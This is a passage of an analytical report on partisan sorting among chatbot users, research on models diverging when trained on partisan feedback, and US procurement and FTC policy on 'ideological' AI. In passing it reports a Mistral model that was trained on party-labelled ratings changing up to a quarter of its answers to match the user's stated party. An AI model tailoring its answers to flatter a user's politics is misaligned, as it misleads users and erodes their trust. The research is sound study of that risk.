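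Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The answers expressed more ambivalence, readers found them more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A later version of the abstract reports greater interest on average, without singling out Republicans. Hall thinks the findings suggest that people in both parties do not want a chatbot that keeps them in an echo chamber.

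The Republican result fits a less hopeful reading equally well. If the original answers leaned left, a neutral answer was closer to Republicans' own views, and they may have liked it for that reason. Greater interest among Democrats would be better evidence that people want neutrality, because the neutral answer was further from many Democrats' views. The comparison also gave nobody the option of choosing a right-leaning chatbot over a neutral one.

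### What people choose

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 experiment by Michael Heseltine and others. The researchers had 1,884 Americans evaluate answers from four AI systems and later pick a system for a task that paid them for accuracy. Participants were randomly assigned to see either the brand names or neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the paid one.

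Payment should have encouraged people to ignore politics and choose the most accurate system. It evidently did not remove the gap, but we can't say that it widened it, because participants had more experience of the systems by the time they began the paid task. In that task, 71% went back to a system they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates for each group imply that about 77% did so when they saw brand names and 65% when they did not. Random choice among four systems would give 25%, so brand names alone do not explain why people returned to the same system.

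These choices might differ from the interest people express in surveys for several reasons. It is easy to tell a researcher that you would use a balanced chatbot. A survey that hides the brand also removes information people use when they choose. Paying for accuracy does not help much if each side believes that the chatbot it agrees with is the accurate one. In Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall himself cites research suggesting that users prefer chatbots that share their politics even though these leave them less informed. The two findings are also compatible, since a Republican can prefer a neutral chatbot to a left-leaning one and a right-leaning chatbot to both.

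Choosing a chatbot that shares one's politics may do less harm than expected. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking bots from GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-wing ideology, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. In one study 412 people used both bots, and in another 293 people chose which to use. Whichever bot they used, people generally came to trust false headlines less and true ones more. The bot's politics mattered only for true headlines from the other side, which gained less trust when people saw the bot as politically distant. However, people also followed the bots when the bots were wrong.

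### How sorting could change the models

So far the chatbots themselves have stayed fixed while people chose among them. Törnberg and colleagues ask what happens if companies also train chatbots on their users' reactions. They describe a cycle:

1. Democrats and Republicans choose different chatbots, which is called political sorting.
2. Each company collects ratings from its own users, so each chatbot learns mostly from one party.
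3. The chatbots begin to answer political questions differently.
4. Users notice, which gives them another reason to choose the chatbot on their side.

To test whether partisan ratings make models diverge, the researchers trained two copies of the same open model on the preferences of simulated users. One copy's users were 90% Democratic, and the other's were 90% Republican. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions. Simulated Democrats preferred whichever answer was most popular among real Democrats in Pew's surveys, and simulated Republicans preferred the one most popular among real Republicans. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ sharply and counted how often the copies chose different answers.

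| Model | Different answers, stronger training | Different answers, gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

The stronger training used two passes through the data instead of one and made larger adjustments. This made a thirteenfold difference for Qwen, so the results depend heavily on how intensively a company trains on its users' ratings.

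Some of the differences could be accidents of training, because the researchers did not train any pair of these models on the same mix of users for comparison. The direction of the differences is less likely to be an accident, because in all five runs for each model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favoured more. For any one model, that would happen by chance one time in 32. In Qwen the effect also spread to subjects that the researchers had left out of the training, but in Mistral it did so reliably only for economic policy and welfare.

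The effect nearly disappeared when the ratings came from the general population instead of separate audiences. In a smaller Qwen model, the two copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, on 16.9% when half of the ratings came from the general population, and on 3.8% when all of them did. The researchers ran each condition once, but the fall is too large to be noise. They also report that differences grew as more users rated each question, from 20.6% with 10 users to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. This trend is less certain, because 20 users per question gave 26.9% in one experiment and 31.9% in the other, a gap almost as large as the steps in the trend.

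### From a choice gap to a spiral

To connect the training results to people's choices, Törnberg and colleagues use a formula for two chatbots, one nearer to Democrats and one nearer to Republicans:

gap = tanh(αd)

The gap is the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who choose a given chatbot. The researchers place users and chatbots on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The congenial chatbot is closer to the user than the other by 2d, and α measures how strongly users respond to that difference. At first tanh rises almost in proportion to its input, then it levels off, so the gap can never exceed 100%.

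If d is 0.10, the 19.9-point gap in the paid task gives α = atanh(0.199) / 0.10, or about 2.02. In a market with only two chatbots, about 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans would choose the left-leaning one. If the chatbots changed enough to raise d to 0.20, the gap would be tanh(2.02 × 0.20), or about 38 points, and about 69% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans would choose the left-leaning chatbot.

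Nobody measured d. If it were 0.05, the same gap would give an α of 4.03, which would mean users were twice as sensitive to politics. In the formula, the whole gap also comes from political fit, although brand and quality matter too.

The researchers put these estimates into a simulation with 5,000 users and four chatbots. In each round, users choose a chatbot, and each chatbot moves 5% of the way towards its audience's average view and 1% of the way back to the centre. If its audience stayed the same, a chatbot would settle five-sixths of the way from the centre to that average. Small initial differences between the chatbots grew, and their left-to-right order usually stayed the same. When the researchers shuffled the users' feedback so that chatbots no longer learned from their own audiences, the differences largely disappeared.

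The main simulation sets α at 4, near the top of the range that the experiment supports. With other plausible values the differences grew only sometimes, so the simulation shows that a spiral is possible but not that one is likely. The training experiment split its audiences 90 to 10, a much wider division than the roughly 60 to 40 that corresponds to the gap in the paid task. The simulated users had no views beyond their party's most popular answer, and the models were small open ones that answered multiple-choice questions. Törnberg and colleagues did not test any deployed chatbot, or whether people would notice the differences that the training produced.

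xAI changed Grok in 2025 by rewriting its prompt, sometimes within days of a complaint from Musk, rather than by learning from users' ratings. The spiral would be slower, and harder to see because companies disclose little about how they use feedback.

A company could also keep both parties' supporters as users by letting one chatbot tell each group what it wants to hear. After the researchers trained Mistral on ratings labelled by party, 19–24% of its answers changed when it was told the user's party. For Qwen, the figure was only 3–4%.

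Hall told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he sees an advantage in separate chatbots for different political views, because no company would then be dictating values to everyone. But he also asks whether it is good for people to use a chatbot that only tells them what they already believe. If Republicans mostly used one company's chatbot and Democrats another's, preventing the spiral by mixing feedback would be difficult, because the companies would have to cooperate and agree on whose preferences the shared feedback should represent.

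## The US government as a buyer

In July 2025, the US government set out to write its demands for chatbots into the contracts under which it buys them. Its demands about ideology were strictest in a June 2026 draft. By October they had mostly disappeared from the main contract clause for AI, though they remained in federal policy.

### The order of July 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order's stated reason is that ideology built into AI models makes their answers less accurate. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines broadly to include distorting facts about race or sex and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

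The order gives three examples of bias in AI models, none of it right-wing. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in images, as Gemini had. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The third told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so would prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It tells agencies to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles:

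- Truth-seeking: an LLM must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

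The neutrality principle combines a rule about the model with a rule about its developer. A chatbot that leans left because of its training text, though nobody intended it to, could break only the first rule. Sergey Brin described Gemini's lean in roughly those terms in 2024. Tests like Rozado's can detect a lean, but they can't show that a developer intended it.

The exception allows a chatbot to write a progressive or conservative essay when a user asks for one. It also allows a company to build in a political judgment if users can readily find out about it. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. Read literally, the exception would have covered much of what xAI did to Grok that same month, because xAI publishes Grok's prompt. But telling Grok to assume that the media are biased might still have conflicted with the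 order's truth-seeking principle.

The order allows exceptions for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and weapons. For other systems, if a vendor breaks the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

### Objections and replies

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that vendors cannot tell whether they comply. It called terms such as "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" subjective and untestable, and asked for objective criteria or an established test. It also pointed out that no current LLM can guarantee truthful answers. The order does not specify whether a neutral chatbot should refuse political questions, present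 both sides or take a middle position. Some scholars argue that true neutrality is impossible because even silence helps one side.

The order partly addresses this objection by requiring the guidance for agencies to take account of technical limitations and leave vendors room for different approaches. A buyer also doesn't need perfect neutrality, only a way to tell which chatbots are more balanced, and researchers have built several tests for that. But the tests give different results. OpenAI's models were nearly neutral in Anthropic's test but leaned heavily left in the *Washington Post*'s. "Neutral" could be a workable contract term if the government named a test, but the order names none.

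The two principles can also conflict. If a federal employee asks an LLM to summarise research on racial discrimination in hiring, a truthful summary would probably have to mention unconscious bias, if only to report the dispute over it. Yet the order lists the incorporation of that concept as an example of DEI. An official could sensibly read the order as banning only the promotion of such ideas, but the text does not distinguish between promoting them and mentioning them.

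Another objection is that the order favours one side. Its title, its examples and the only ideology it names all concern left-wing bias. In its defence, the ban covers any partisan judgment, and DEI appears only as an example. A developer who secretly slanted a model to the right would also break the rule, though the wording can't show whether officials would enforce it in such a case.

Civil liberties groups worry about pressure on speech. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that officials could label particular content "ideological" and refuse to work with a company because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought even the softened rules of October 2026 left some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

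The White House answers in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is a good reply as long as a company can satisfy the government with a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot unchanged. It is weaker when the rules apply to training, because a separate model for federal customers would cost far more than a separate prompt. A company might instead change the model that everyone uses.

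### From the order to the contracts

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, 120 days to write guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline. The memo, known as M-26-04, tells agencies to put the principles into every new LLM contract and, where practicable, into existing ones. It repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It keeps the exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see.

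M-26-04 mainly requires documents. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can request system prompts, details of blocked content, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of such a test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, the same design Anthropic had published a month earlier. But an agency that requests only the minimum may never see the results of a political bias test.

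Vought also notes in the memo that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and that chatbots that serve the public may need more documentation. The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although he encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

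The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, then tried to turn the principles into a standard clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft released in March, asked contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to comply. But it was harsher than the memo in other respects, because it named DEI again and dropped the exception for users. A company could no longer use that exception to defend a slant it had disclosed.

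The March draft also barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the company's own "discretionary policies". That would have ruled out a common way of staying neutral, which is to refuse political questions, as Gemini did with every one in the Brookings test. The draft let the government test a system at any time for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to disclose.

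GSA published a second draft on 17 June. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the draft no longer mentioned DEI but listed the methods that contractors must not use to introduce ideological judgments, including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, points out that the draft removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance.

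GSA received more than 75 comments on this draft, many of them about who should be responsible for a model's behaviour. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that neutrality depends mostly on the model's training and not on the prompts that a reseller adds. This is only partly right, because Grok's answers changed considerably in 2025 when xAI changed a few lines of its prompt. A reseller can therefore influence a model's slant, though it cannot guarantee neutrality.

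ACT (2026), a technology trade group, warned that the principles could catch ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data. The concern is reasonable because training data can already lean left, as Ceron and colleagues found. A developer who used such data unchanged would train on a skewed collection, but removing left-leaning documents to balance it would mean selecting data on political grounds. The draft did not make clear which the government wanted.

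The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. Keeping a test secret does help, because a company can train a model to pass a test it has seen. But tests give such different results that whoever picks a secret one has a lot of control over which chatbots fail.

GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the LLM answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. The clause therefore keeps a softer form of the truth-seeking principle but largely omits the neutrality principle.

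| Document | What vendors must do | Wording on ideology | Removal costs if the contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Supply an LLM developed under the principles | Bans intentional ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them; names DEI | Vendor pays, after time to fix the problem |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | Supply documents showing compliance | Same ban and exception; does not name DEI | Not mentioned |
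| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to comply | Same ban without the exception; names DEI | Vendor pays reasonable costs |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | Ban lists training data, fine-tuning and prompts; does not name DEI | Vendor pays up to a percentage set in each contract |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" at factual answers | Ban mostly gone; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Vendor pays up to 25% of the order |

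GSA said it had revised the clause in response to feedback. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and told Will that the changes show how unworkable the requirement was. This suggests that vendors pressured the government into changing the contract wording. It is much harder to show that government pressure changed a model.

On request, contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods tied to the principles, even though the clause no longer lists the principles. They must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the answers. The government can suspend an LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says a formal rulemaking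 will follow, so the wording could change again.

GSA also had no power to repeal Trump's order, and the Pentagon has followed the order more closely. On 20 October, a day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon's contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent a memo reminding the military's buyers that they must comply with the order and M-26-04. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates that came with Tenaglia's memo. One helps officials choose which documents to request, another tells bidders what to submit, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Officials may adapt them to the purchase and its risks. A company could therefore be held to the neutrality principle in a Pentagon contract when hardly any of it appears in a GSA one.

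A vendor could meet many of these demands without altering its model, by sending documents it already has or adding a prompt for government users. The contract terms are good evidence of what officials want. Finding out whether those terms changed the models would require testing the same products before and after. The Brookings retest came too early for this, around September 2025, before OMB had issued its guidance.

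### Who won the contracts

The big American chatbot companies have all won federal business since the spring of 2025, though Anthropic's was interrupted. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that had made deals by September 2025, when xAI joined them. GSA's *Buy SI*, an official price list whose title uses the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence", showed these chatbot offers on 25 November 2026:

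| Company | Product | Price for federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | 40% discount on usage until January 2029 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% discount on usage until December 2028 |
| Perplexity | Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency until March 2027 |
| xAI | Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

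The prices affect how much pressure the government can apply through a contract. A company that charges an agency $0.42 loses almost no revenue if the agency cancels, and the 25% cap on removal costs would come to about ten cents. Such a company has more reason to worry about its reputation and future sales. Under their newer deals, OpenAI and Anthropic charge for usage, so they now have more revenue to lose.

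xAI's deal is an awkward case for the claim that the government wants neutral chatbots. GSA (2025) announced it on 25 September 2025, two months after the order and less than three months after Grok had praised Hitler. The announcement mentions neither the order nor the episode. However, agencies did not yet have OMB's guidance or the contract terms that followed from it. The government may also have bought something like the more neutral version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses. The deal shows that Grok's record did not disqualify it, but not that officials preferred its politics.

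A price list would not show whether an agency had rejected or dropped a chatbot because of its political leaning. The best-known break between the government and an AI company was over military use rather than a chatbot's politics. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on limits to military use. Officials called the company "woke", and the government told agencies to stop using its products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's March draft in the aftermath of this dispute. The draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose".

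The officials used "woke" to describe a company that set conditions on its customers. That use of the word has little to do with how Claude answers questions about race or gender. By November, GSA was again offering Claude to all federal agencies.

### Undisclosed steering as deception

The order applies only to what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would cover chatbots sold to anyone. The FTC (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts a chatbot's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. It reasons that companies lead people to expect objective and accurate answers, through what they say or imply, and that federal law already bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct.

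On this theory, a company's risk depends on what it has promised. Gab advertises Arya as conservative, so a customer who gets conservative answers has little to complain about. xAI has promised "political neutrality", so a customer could object more easily if it secretly steered Grok to the right. As with the order, a company could protect itself by disclosing any such steering. The FTC would still need evidence that a company had distorted the answers on purpose, and a test score showing a left or right lean would not be enough.

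McSherry's worry about GSA's tests, that officials could decide which content is ideological, applies more strongly to the FTC. A company can escape a procurement rule by not selling to the government, but it can't avoid the FTC without leaving the American market. The usual defence of FTC enforcement is that the law punishes deception, not opinion. That defence works well when a company has broken an explicit promise, but less well when a promise of objectivity is only implied, because the FTC would first have to decide what an objective answer was.

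The proposal also targets state laws. Trump told the FTC in December 2025 to address laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs", and the FTC says Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to serve the state's ideological objectives. It argues that federal rules override such a law where the two conflict. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its supporters would say correcting a discriminatory system makes it fairer, but the FTC treats at least some such corrections as distortion.

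The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, which were due by 31 July 2026. The announcement gives no date for a final version. A final statement would explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law, but courts would not have to accept its interpretation.
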